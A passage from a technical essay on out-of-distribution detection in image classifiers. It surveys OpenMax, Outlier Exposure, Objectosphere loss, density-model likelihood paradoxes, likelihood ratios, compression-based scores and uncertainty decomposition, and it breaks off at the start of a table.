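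The letter A has logits (3.5, −1, −2.5), which are 5.6 units from the average 4. If the fitted curve gave an outlier probability of 0.6 and OpenMax corrected only the top class, the logit for 4 would fall to 1.4 and the unknown class would get 2.1. The probability of "4" would then drop from 0.99 to 0.32, "unknown" would get 0.64, and OpenMax would reject the A. Making the features of the clean 4 ten times larger pushes its ordinary softmax probability even closer to 1, but it also puts the input 88 units from the average, well outside the class.

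Unfortunately, the smudged 4 is 5.5 units from the average, almost exactly as far as the A, so OpenMax would reject it too.

Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding the OpenMax probabilities limits open space risk, but they measure that risk in the space of logits. Changing an image without changing its logits doesn't change the classifier's decision. A small closed region of logits can therefore correspond to an enormous variety of images, including images of things the network has no features for.

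### Fooling images and unseen classes

For the main test, Bendale and Boult used AlexNet, an early image network, with the thousand classes of ImageNet. They mixed 50,000 photographs of known classes with 15,000 photographs from 360 unseen categories and 15,000 "fooling images". Other researchers had made the fooling images by adjusting pictures until a network assigned them to a class with near certainty, although most are unrecognizable to people. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (about 4 percent of the test) than softmax did with its best threshold.

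That total combines new categories with meaningless pictures. Bendale and Boult say OpenMax rejects fooling images very well, but their examples suggest that it treats new categories quite differently. For one fooling image, the probability of "baseball" fell from 1.00 under softmax to 0.00 under OpenMax, and for another, the probability of "hammerhead" fell from 0.98 to 0.00. For a photograph of rocks that the network also took for a baseball, the probability rose from 0.15 to 0.17. For an unfamiliar fish that it took for a hammerhead, the probability fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

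These four examples were chosen, but they have a sensible explanation. The procedure that makes a fooling image drives up one logit without reproducing the logits of related classes, so the full list of logits ends up far from the class average. An unseen species of shark produces roughly the logit pattern of a known shark, only weaker, and may land inside the surface, so OpenMax still needs the threshold on low probabilities. The result does not carry over to plain static, because nobody has tuned static to raise a particular class's logit.

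### Penalizing the volume of the known classes

Alex Turner's post *Open-Category Classification* (2018) proposes building tight boundaries during training. Let V be the proportion of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to known classes, and V̂ a rescaled version of it, since the raw proportion would be too small to affect training. For an image x with label y, a classifier f with weights θ would minimize

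L(y, f_θ(x)) + λ₁R(θ) + λ₂V̂(f_θ)

Here L penalizes wrong labels, R penalizes complicated classifiers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The volume penalty alone would shrink each class to its training images, but R penalizes such a contorted shape. The classifier may leave one unusual 4 outside the boundary because including it would add too much volume. If more 4s like it appear, their combined errors eventually outweigh the penalty for the added volume, and the boundary expands to include them. Repetition has this effect only for examples that somebody has already labelled.

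A commenter on the post first considered multiplying V̂ by L, then saw why the penalty has to be added. A classifier that labels everything unknown has a volume of zero, so the product is zero no matter how many 4s it gets wrong, while the sum still includes those errors.

Measuring V is the harder problem. If an image were a single pixel with 256 grey levels, and a decision tree answered "dog" for levels below 64, we could tell from the tree that "dog" takes up a quarter of the space. But the number of possible 256 by 256 pixel colour images has more than 470,000 digits. Random sampling helps little, because practically every sample is noise.

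Penalizing pixel volume would also do little to make the classifier reject new categories, though it would push static out of the digit classes. Letters take up so little of pixel space that the classifier could accept every letter as a digit and V would hardly change.

Turner prefers to measure volume in the compressed space of a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces each image to a short list of numbers, called a code, and reconstructs the image from it. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. With 50 dimensions, the inner nine tenths of the radius contain 0.9⁵⁰ of the volume, or about half a percent. It should therefore be enough to search inward from the outside, along a grid of lines, until the classifier assigns a known class. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method also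 requires unfamiliar inputs to get codes that known classes don't occupy. Li and colleagues' network didn't meet this condition when it gave dogs the features of cats.

The post suggests a first test on inputs small enough to count exhaustively, but it reports no experiment.

### Whether an "unknown" class is enough

An early draft of the proposal dismissed the simpler option of teaching the classifier a class called "unknown". A reader objected that many training sets already include a "none of the above" label, and that a network might well learn sensible boundaries from it. To check this, the reader suggested testing the network on unknowns very different from the ones in training.

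Turner answered that such examples bound the known classes only in the directions they cover. The space is then divided into dog, cat and unknown, all three still unbounded, and nothing pushes the classifier to treat "unknown" as the default. The reader replied that a broad enough set of examples would bound the classes in every direction, and suggested generating images around the edge of a class and paying people to judge them. Turner responded that this requires knowing roughly where the edge is. They agreed that the classifier would remain vulnerable to inputs designed to deceive it.

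The disagreement is mostly empirical, and experiments from the end of 2018 bear on it directly.

### Training with letters as the unknowns

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a digit classifier using handwritten letters as examples of unknown inputs. One version had an extra output for "none of the above". They criticize this design because it forces all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, even though some resemble a 4 and others resemble no digit.

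Their alternative, the Entropic Open-Set loss, adds no output. For a digit, it is the usual penalty on the probability of the correct label. For an unknown image, with C known classes and softmax probabilities p(k), it is

−(1/C) Σₖ log p(k)

which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. The toy network gives the letter A probabilities of about 0.987, 0.011 and 0.002, for a penalty of 3.5. With a third for each digit, the penalty would be 1.1, the lowest value possible. Training on letters therefore moves the network towards having no preference among the digits.

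The Objectosphere loss also depends on ‖z‖, the length of the feature vector z. It adds ‖z‖² for an unknown image and max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)² for a known one, both multiplied by a constant. This penalizes known images whose vectors are shorter than ξ and unknown images whose vectors have any length above zero. In the toy network, the smudged 4 has a feature length of 1.75 and the A has a length of 2.06, so training has to find new features that make the 4's vector longer than the A's.

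Ordinary training already tends to give unknown images shorter feature vectors than known ones. In one comparison, the average length was 95 for digits, the known classes, and 32 for unknown images. The Objectosphere loss widened the gap, with averages of 77 for digits and 2 for unknown images.

For the main comparison, Dhamija and colleagues set thresholds that let a given share of unknown images pass as digits, then counted the real digits that the network still accepted and labelled correctly. With 1 percent of the unknown images passing, the results were:

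| Unknown test images | Trained on digits only | "None of the above" class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Letters from typefaces | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, is the fairest test here because the typeface letters belong to an alphabet the network was trained on. Adding an extra class helped a great deal even on Devanagari, which supports Turner's reader. But it also left a quarter of the digits unread at this threshold, so Turner's doubts were reasonable.

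The gains were smaller for photographs. The known classes were those of CIFAR-10. Half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 served as unknowns in training, and the other half as unknowns in testing. The same measure rose from 23 percent for softmax to 34 percent with an extra class and 36 percent with the Objectosphere loss. Multiplying the softmax score by the feature length raised it to 43 percent. On house numbers, the Entropic Open-Set loss did slightly worse than no special training.

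The choice of unknowns also mattered. A digit classifier trained with letters as the unknowns learned to reject photographs too, but one trained with photographs did not learn to reject letters. Photographs are so unlike digits that the network can reject them without learning anything about the exact shape of a 4.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took almost the same approach with a much wider range of unknowns. They fine-tuned trained classifiers on the known images and a large collection of unrelated ones, again training them to give every class equal probability on the unrelated images. The penalty on these outliers has the same formula as in the Entropic Open-Set loss. For small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For larger images, they came from ImageNet's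 roughly 22,000 categories, excluding the thousand usually used for classification.

Their detailed results make it possible to compare new categories with Gaussian static. Each cell gives the AUROC of the top softmax probability before and after Outlier Exposure:

| Known classes | New categories | AUROC, new categories | AUROC, static |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Letters and other characters | 0.979 → 1.000 | 0.982 → 1.000 |
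| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 → 0.933 | 0.947 → 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 → 0.757 | 0.647 → 0.957 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 800 other ImageNet classes | 0.728 → 0.979 | 0.337 → 0.765 |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 → 0.631 | 0.722 → 0.935 |

On CIFAR-100 and on the scenes, the training made static much easier to detect but barely helped with new categories. On the 200 ImageNet classes, new categories were easier to detect than static before the training and much easier after it. The outliers there came from the same parent collection as the new categories, which probably explains much of the improvement. The scene network trained on pictures of objects, which did little to help it detect unfamiliar scenes.

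Hendrycks and colleagues kept the outlier images separate from the test images by removing every CIFAR image from the web collection. The collection surely still contained other pictures of the same kinds of things, so the classifier may have been trained to reject some of the "unseen" categories.

The first row of the table seems to contradict Dhamija and colleagues, since natural photographs did help a digit classifier reject letters. Differences in set-up could explain this. House numbers are themselves colour photographs, the web collection is far more varied than CIFAR-10, and the network already scored 0.979 without the added photographs. Variety does appear to matter, since going from 10 to 30 outlier classes noticeably improved detection for a CIFAR-10 classifier, though going beyond 50 added almost nothing.

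Noise was a poor substitute for real outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the outliers, the network quickly memorized the noise's statistical pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Giving more weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest cases but slightly worsened detection of noise. Adding a separate reject class worked less well than training the network to assign outliers equal probabilities across the known classes.

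### Thresholds and difficult classes

All these methods end with a threshold, and one value rarely works for every unknown category. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a classifier that knows birds and cats. A threshold that separates vehicles from both animals is unsuitable for tigers, which look much more like cats than vehicles do.

Known classes also differ in difficulty, so an overall average can hide classes whose images a detector keeps rejecting. *GHOST* (2025), short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, plots results separately for the easiest and hardest tenth of the known classes. In a test with the MAE-H network and an outside photograph collection as the unknowns, it outperforms the top softmax probability and NNGuide, another detector, on both groups. As the threshold is tightened to reject more unknown images, the other two methods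 rapidly lose known images, while GHOST keeps most of its correct classifications. But a better balance among the known classes doesn't separate new categories from noise in the rejected images.

Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) object in *LORD* that most open-set methods still train an ordinary closed classifier and adapt only the steps that follow. OpenMax fits that description, while Outlier Exposure and the Objectosphere loss change what the network learns.

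### A guarantee, and what it assumes

None of these methods can guarantee catching a given share of unknown inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows that such a guarantee is possible if the user has the right extra data. In its example, again the insect survey, a biologist has a clean set containing only known species and an unlabelled mixed set from the stream. The biologist can also estimate what share π of the mixed set belongs to new species, which Liu and colleagues call aliens.

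Any anomaly detector can supply the scores. Let F(u) be the proportion of a set that scores at or below u. The mixed set is a blend of known items and aliens, so its known part can be subtracted:

F_alien(u) = [F_mixed(u) − (1 − π)F_clean(u)] / π

For example, suppose π = 0.1 and 97 percent of clean items and 88 percent of mixed items fall at or below a threshold. Known items at or below the threshold make up 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873 of the mixed set. The remaining 0.88 − 0.873 = 0.007 are aliens, which is 0.007 / 0.1 = 7 percent of all aliens. The threshold therefore catches 93 percent of aliens and raises false alarms on 3 percent of known items. The algorithm chooses the highest threshold that misses no more than the permitted share of aliens.

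With finite data these proportions are estimates. To keep the extra error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the clean and mixed sets must each contain more than

½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

items. If ε and δ are both 0.05, that is about 315,000 items when a tenth are aliens and 35 million when one in a hundred is. The bound is loose, and on digits and small ImageNet pictures the algorithm came very close to its 95 percent target with about 10,000 items per set.

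The guarantee also holds if the user knows only an upper limit on π, provided that aliens tend to get higher anomaly scores than known items. But in six standard datasets, overestimating π by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. A poor detector still meets the target, but it flags a great many known items to do so. Even with the correct π, false alarm rates on those datasets ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 percent, and false alarms were more frequent on images.

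The method also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. This may be reasonable for insects in a stream, but Liu and colleagues say it is inappropriate when an adversary chooses the inputs. The guarantee also applies only to aliens as a whole, so if 95 percent of them were static and 5 percent were letters, a detector could miss every letter and still meet its target.

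Rejecting unknowns is harder without a sample of them to train on. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) studies when a detector can be "probably approximately correct", meaning that with enough training data it is very likely to come close to the best achievable performance. The paper gives a necessary condition for this guarantee and proves that the guarantee is impossible in several scenarios. Some limit must exist because a system trained only on digits has to accept some region of inputs and reject the rest, and nothing in the digits determines whether a future category will fall inside the accepted region.

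Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in some practical cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) replaces uniform learnability, which requires a single amount of data to suffice for every case the theory allows, with non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount vary with the case. Under this weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper provides algorithms for the learnable cases. The user may not know in advance how much data a particular case needs, so this is less reassuring in practice than a fixed number would be.

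### One bin for letters and static

After Outlier Exposure with suitable training examples, the house-number network separated both letters and static from digits almost perfectly. None of the experiments measured how well the scores separated letters from static, and the training gives no reason to expect a difference, because every unknown image has the same target, an equal probability for each digit. With the Objectosphere loss, a network that met the target perfectly would even turn the A and the static into the same feature vector, a row of zeros.

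One could add a second reject class and fill it with generated static. But the network trained on noisy outliers memorized them, so this class might recognize only the kinds of noise in its training set. The classifier would still put any other strange input, including noise from a differently broken camera, in the same class as the letters.

Bendale and Boult suggest that people could label the rejected images so that the system can learn new categories, or that the system could process the images again. In one example, nearly invisible changes to a photograph of a hammerhead had made the network classify it as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected the altered picture, but after a slight blur, it accepted the picture as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. Reprocessing can recover the correct label for some corrupted familiar inputs, but it can't tell an A from static, because neither has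 a correct digit label. Grouping the rejected images by similarity might separate the two, but it would need features in which one A still resembles another, and the Objectosphere loss trains the network to erase those features.

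## Modelling the probability of the input itself

The digit reader's softmax assumes that every image shows a digit. A density model might be able to check that assumption, because it estimates p(x), the probability density of the image itself, without labels.

The obvious rule is to treat improbable inputs as strange. Dietterich scores an input by its surprisal, −log p(x). In his example, he fits a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, to 100 points scattered around (2, 2). The surprisal is 2.2 at the centre of the curve and 9.6 at (3, −2), well off the trend of the data. This rule also seems to give the digit classes the outer edge they lacked. A logit can grow without limit, but a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so it can't stay high everywhere.

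Images need more flexible models than a single Gaussian. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through an image value by value and predicts each one from those before it:

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

Suppose the model gives black a probability of 0.99 for a pixel in an empty corner. A black pixel then adds −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits, to the image's negative log-probability, while a white one adds at least 6.6 bits. A flow model such as Glow instead learns a reversible transformation between images and points in a Gaussian distribution. The density of an image is the Gaussian density at its corresponding point, adjusted for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

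An image's likelihood is the density that a model assigns to it. Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The figure is also roughly the number of bits per value to which the model could compress the image, compared with 8 uncompressed.

### House numbers that seem more probable than photographs

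Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 photographs and another on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They then tested each on a simpler collection it had never seen, and also on static and on images of a single shade. The average bits per dimension were:

| Test images | Model trained on photographs | Model trained on clothing |
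|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind, not used in training | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar collection | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| Single shade | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Static | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar collection a higher likelihood than the familiar one. Across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized image, the first model used about 3,300 fewer bits to encode an average house number than an average photograph. A detector that rejects improbable images would reject the static but accept the house numbers, and it would accept a blank grey square most readily.

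PixelCNN, a variational autoencoder and an average of five Glow models had the same problem. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The problem occurs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gives photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

A simple Gaussian shows how this can happen. If its variance is σ², data with the same mean but variance v has an average log density equal to a constant minus v/(2σ²). Data that varies less than the training data around the same mean therefore gets a higher average log density. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation of the same form for a restricted version of Glow. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less in all three colour channels, so the formula correctly predicts that they get the higher likelihood.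 It also predicts that fading an image towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, which happened for both collections. The derivation is crude because it approximates the density around a single point, but the fading prediction was a fair test of it.

### Typical images and probable images

A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that high density was the wrong thing to look for. In a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the density at a distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), while the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹. The probability that a sample lands in the shell is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks at r = √3071, or about 55.

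Nearly every sample therefore lies about 55 units from the centre. The grey image at the centre has e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of a typical sample, but the model will never produce it in practice. Glow seems to behave similarly, since samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers.

The typicality test therefore rejects inputs whose surprisal is unusually low as well as those whose surprisal is unusually high. For a batch of M images it checks whether

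| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the average surprisal of the training images. To choose ε, the researchers drew many batches from familiar images held back from training and took the value that 99 percent of those batches stayed under. For a single point in the Gaussian above, the left side is half the difference between r² and 3,072. It is close to zero at a distance of 55 and 1,536 at the centre, so the test rejects the grey image.

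With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches of them, but only about 1 percent of familiar batches. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tried a similar two-sided score on single images in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. The score's AUROC was 0.845 for house numbers and 1.000 for static, but only 0.576 for CIFAR-100.

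Larger batches help because averaging smooths out the variation between individual images. However, the test does not check whether the images in a batch resemble one another. Based on the figures in the table above, a batch of 13 grey squares and 3 squares of static would average 3.44 bits per dimension. Real photographs average 3.46, so the batch would probably pass as typical.

Even a large batch drawn entirely from one unfamiliar dataset can pass this test. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, the test flagged only 1 percent of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many typefaces. That was fewer than the 5 percent of clothing batches it flagged by mistake, because the letters and clothing had nearly identical surprisals. The result can depend entirely on the type of model. With a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing, the test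 flagged 99 percent of pairs of letters. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average surprisal of CIFAR images was closer to that of the training faces than the average for unseen faces was, so no threshold would have separated the CIFAR images from unseen faces.

### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that models can assign high probability to unfamiliar inputs because of their backgrounds. They divide an input into a background part x_B, such as the black area around a digit, and a semantic part x_S, such as the digit's strokes. If the two are independent, p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S), and a large, easily predicted background can dominate the product.

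Their method trains a second model of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data. The corruption replaces each value with a random one at a set rate, usually 10 to 20 percent, which destroys the fine patterns but preserves the overall statistics. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels out.

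Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main model needs 20 bits for the background of a familiar 4 and 60 for its strokes. A simple unfamiliar sign takes 10 bits for its background and 50 for its strokes, so by likelihood alone the sign (60 bits) looks more familiar than the 4 (80 bits). The background model needs the same 20 and 10 bits for the backgrounds, but 110 for the strokes of the 4 and 45 for those of the sign. The score is the background model's total minus the main model's, which is 130 − 80 = 50 for the 4 and 55 − 60 = −5 for the sign, so the 4 now looks more familiar.

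The main test used bacterial DNA, where new categories are a practical problem. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60 to 80 percent of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria. They trained on known bacterial classes and tested on classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of only 0.626, largely because it depended on the share of G and C bases in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria. The ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, a real improvement on a hard task but still far from reliable detection.

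Ren and colleagues also want a detector to catch contamination, such as DNA from the patient. A biologist would want to study an unknown bacterium and throw away the contamination, but the ratio only measures how much better the main model predicts a sequence than the background model does. Random letters should also score low, because the background model is trained on corrupted sequences and assigns them a higher probability than the main model does.

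### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues suspected that simple images get high likelihoods regardless of their content. To test this, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They also compressed images with lossless compressors such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was −0.9 or stronger on every test dataset.

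Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own cost:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

This is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores an image in L bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so it can serve as a background model for images of every kind. A positive S means that the general compressor needs fewer bits for the image than the model trained on familiar images does, which is evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

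With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| Test images | Likelihood alone | Compressed size alone | Corrected score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 |
| Static | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction fixes the house numbers, and because the table lists static and other unfamiliar images separately, it also shows which of them remain difficult. Static is trivial to detect, while CIFAR-100, with new categories photographed much like the old ones, is hard. Even 0.736 flatters the method, because unseen CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618 against the training photographs, where an ideal detector would score 0.5. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, CIFAR-100 fell to 0.535. (Serrà and colleagues also warn that some categories in CIFAR-100 overlap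 with those in CIFAR-10.)

The score depends heavily on the choice of compressor. For a Glow model trained on images of clothing, handwritten digits scored 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

The corrected score S is high for both static and house numbers, so it can't separate them. Compressed size L separates them almost perfectly, because static took more space than nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph and house numbers took less than most. A system that kept both numbers could use S to decide whether an image is unfamiliar and L to decide whether it has any pattern.

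### Short descriptions and the two-part code

Compression gives a more precise meaning to "structure". An image has structure if some description of it is much shorter than a list of its pixels. The letter A, for example, can be described as two slanted strokes that meet at the top, with a bar between them. Static almost never has such a short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible images. Among bit strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter.

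The principle of minimum description length uses this to choose between explanations. It prefers the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(data | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(data | H) the number needed to describe the data with its help. Charging for both parts prevents cheating. A hypothesis that lists every pixel makes the second part free, but the first part is then as long as the image.

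Consider a digit reader with images of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, so that writing out an image takes 784 bits. Suppose a model of digits, already paid for, describes an A in 350 bits, because the letter at least has pen strokes. A new template for the letter A costs 600 bits to state and then describes each A in 150. The totals, again with invented costs, are:

| Images | Digit model | Pixel by pixel | New template |
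|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 350 | 784 | 600 + 150 = 750 |
| Four As | 1,400 | 3,136 | 600 + 600 = 1,200 |
| One square of static | 900 | 784 | more than 784 |
| Four squares of static | 3,600 | 3,136 | more than 3,136 |

A single A compresses to less than half its raw size, which shows that it has structure, but one example doesn't justify a new category. Three As take 1,050 bits with or without a template, and four take fewer bits with one. (Mixture models that can add a cluster involve a similar trade-off.) A template never saves bits on static, however much there is, because knowing one square doesn't help to describe the next.

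Prior knowledge can change this result. If the system already has a vocabulary of strokes and joins, describing the template might take 100 bits instead of 600. One A would then take 250 bits in all, less than the 350 under the digit model, so a single example would be enough to justify the new category. Under minimum description length, a category can be worth adding either because its examples recur or because prior knowledge shortens its description.

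Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton had earlier proposed a similar method, which classes a sequence as atypical if a code of its own describes it in fewer bits than the best code for typical sequences. Their work dealt mainly with strings of bits, and Serrà and colleagues consider its assumptions too restrictive for neural networks.

The ideal measure of structure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data, but no program can compute it for every input. If one could, we could write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above a million bits. That program might be only ten thousand bits long, including the part that calculates complexity. But it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

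A real compressor therefore gives only an upper limit on the length of an image's shortest description. If it shrinks an image, the image has a pattern, but if it fails, the image may still have a pattern that the compressor can't find. For example, PNG can't compress an encrypted photograph any better than static. The same is true of the output of a computer's random number generator, even though a short program produces it from a short starting value. No method can reliably certify that an input has no pattern.

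Having a pattern is also not the same as being worth learning. A blank grey square compresses better than any photograph, and static smoothed into blotches compresses better than raw static. (Checking whether a learner's predictions improve with practice is another way to approach this.)

### The re-expression objection

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better models would not rescue the rule that improbable inputs are strange. Their reason is that density depends on how one chooses to write the data down. If an invertible function f converts x into z, then in one dimension

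p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose a camera records brightness x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A dark value of 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and a bright value of 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so the dark value looks stranger. The camera could store x² or x⁴ instead without changing the scene or the information in the file. With x², the density is 1 everywhere, so neither value looks strange. With x⁴, the density is 1/(2x²), which is 50 for the dark value and 0.62 for the bright one, so the bright value looks stranger.

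Le Lan and Dinh hold that a sound anomaly detector with unlimited data should give the same result however the input is represented. They prove that density methods can violate this requirement. For nearly any ranking of the inputs, some continuous, reversible change of representation produces densities that match it, even if only one coordinate changes. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution the same. The typicality test has the same weakness because it also depends on density.

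They also give an example that needs no such engineering. In an image made of random pixels, nearly all are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The near-black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the range of the white pixels, so the two groups have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags a rare shade of dark grey that is hard to distinguish from the black, but not the white pixels, which any person would pick out.

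Dietterich replies that we should not estimate densities over pixels. The density at a point is useful as a stand-in for the probability of a small neighbourhood around it, and that neighbourhood should contain images with similar content. He recommends learning a space in which images of the same objects lie close together and estimating density there. Le Lan and Dinh correctly warn that even a space of purely meaningful variables can be re-expressed so that density ranks the inputs in any order. This doesn't defeat Dietterich's proposal, because someone who chooses a space for its meaningful distances has a reason not to distort it. However, the choice of space then contributes prior knowledge that the density alone cannot supply.

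Likelihood ratios avoid the problem in another way. Re-expressing the data divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the method of Ren and colleagues gives the same score in any representation if both models are accurate. Le Lan and Dinh endorse such ratios but point out that the background model amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. For Serrà and colleagues' score, the factor cancels only in principle, because a real compressor such as PNG may compress re-expressed pixels much less effectively. Kolmogorov complexity is less sensitive to representation. If a short program converts one format into the other, the shortest descriptions in the two formats differ in length by no more than about the length of that program.

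Another reply attributes the paradox to errors in the trained models. According to Le Lan and Dinh, work published around the same time as theirs assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give house numbers a density of zero, which stays zero under re-expression. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs gives every image a nonzero density. Both points can be right, because real models surely give house numbers far too much probability, and a perfect model would still not provide a general definition of strangeness.

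Digital images also take discrete values, and renaming a discrete value doesn't change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but note that somebody still has to decide how finely to divide the inputs and which ones to count as the same. In their example, the category "white pixel" is plainly rare only after somebody has defined it.

### Diffusion models and densities over features

Diffusion models learn to predict the random noise added to training images. Many detectors corrupt a test image, have the model reconstruct it, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unusual. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) uses the model's approximate likelihood instead. It finds that diffusion models still have older models' bias towards simple images, particularly in the part of the likelihood that comes from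 small amounts of added noise. A likelihood ratio corrected for complexity gives results comparable to those of the best detectors based on generative models.

In *NODI*, Zhou, Zhou and Li (2024) apply diffusion to a classifier's feature vectors, much as Dietterich recommended. They rescale the training vectors to a common length, add noise to them, and train a model to predict the noise. For each known class, the model estimates how much noise would have turned a familiar feature vector into the test image's vector, and the smallest estimate is the score. They also derive the ideal prediction directly, as an average over the training vectors that gives nearby ones the most weight. On the three transformer-based networks they tested, this prediction performed almost identically to the trained model, so there the method is in effect a refined measure of distance to the training data.

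With ImageNet as the known data, NODI raised the AUROC by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points over earlier methods on four collections of photographs fairly similar to ImageNet's. On textures and handwritten digits, which are easier to detect, the gain with transformers was about one point. All six collections contain images with patterns rather than static, so the results don't show how NODI would treat a structureless input.

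The Mahalanobis distance is a simpler way to model the density of features, since the squared distance to a class is twice the surprisal under a Gaussian, apart from constants. RMDS++, the version in Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, is in effect a likelihood ratio, because it corrects for the training data as a whole by using what amounts to a Gaussian background model. Such methods avoid much of the bias towards plain backgrounds, but even a perfect density model of the features would fail to detect a dog as new if its features matched those of a cat.

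## Uncertainty that learning can reduce and uncertainty it cannot

After seeing fifty examples of the letter A, a network could learn roughly what the next one will look like, but after fifty squares of static it could predict almost nothing about the next square. This resembles the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. A network that could measure the two separately might therefore be able to tell a new category from noise.

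### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

The probabilities from one network don't show which kind of uncertainty is present. If the digit reader gives 4 and 9 equal probability, the image may be ambiguous, or the network may have learned too little about images of that kind. Researchers therefore compare several networks. An ensemble consists of networks that learned from the same data but started from different random weights. A Bayesian neural network instead learns a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution gives a slightly different network. Either way, M networks produce M lists of probabilities for each image, p₁ to p_M, with an average of p̄.

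Entropy measures how uncertain a list of probabilities is, in bits:

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)

It is zero if one class has all the probability, one bit for an even split between two classes and about 3.3 bits for an even split among ten. The entropy of the average prediction divides into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The first part, the average entropy of the members' predictions, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

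Here are three cases with two members and only the classes 4 and 9:

| Member 1 (4, 9) | Member 2 (4, 9) | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
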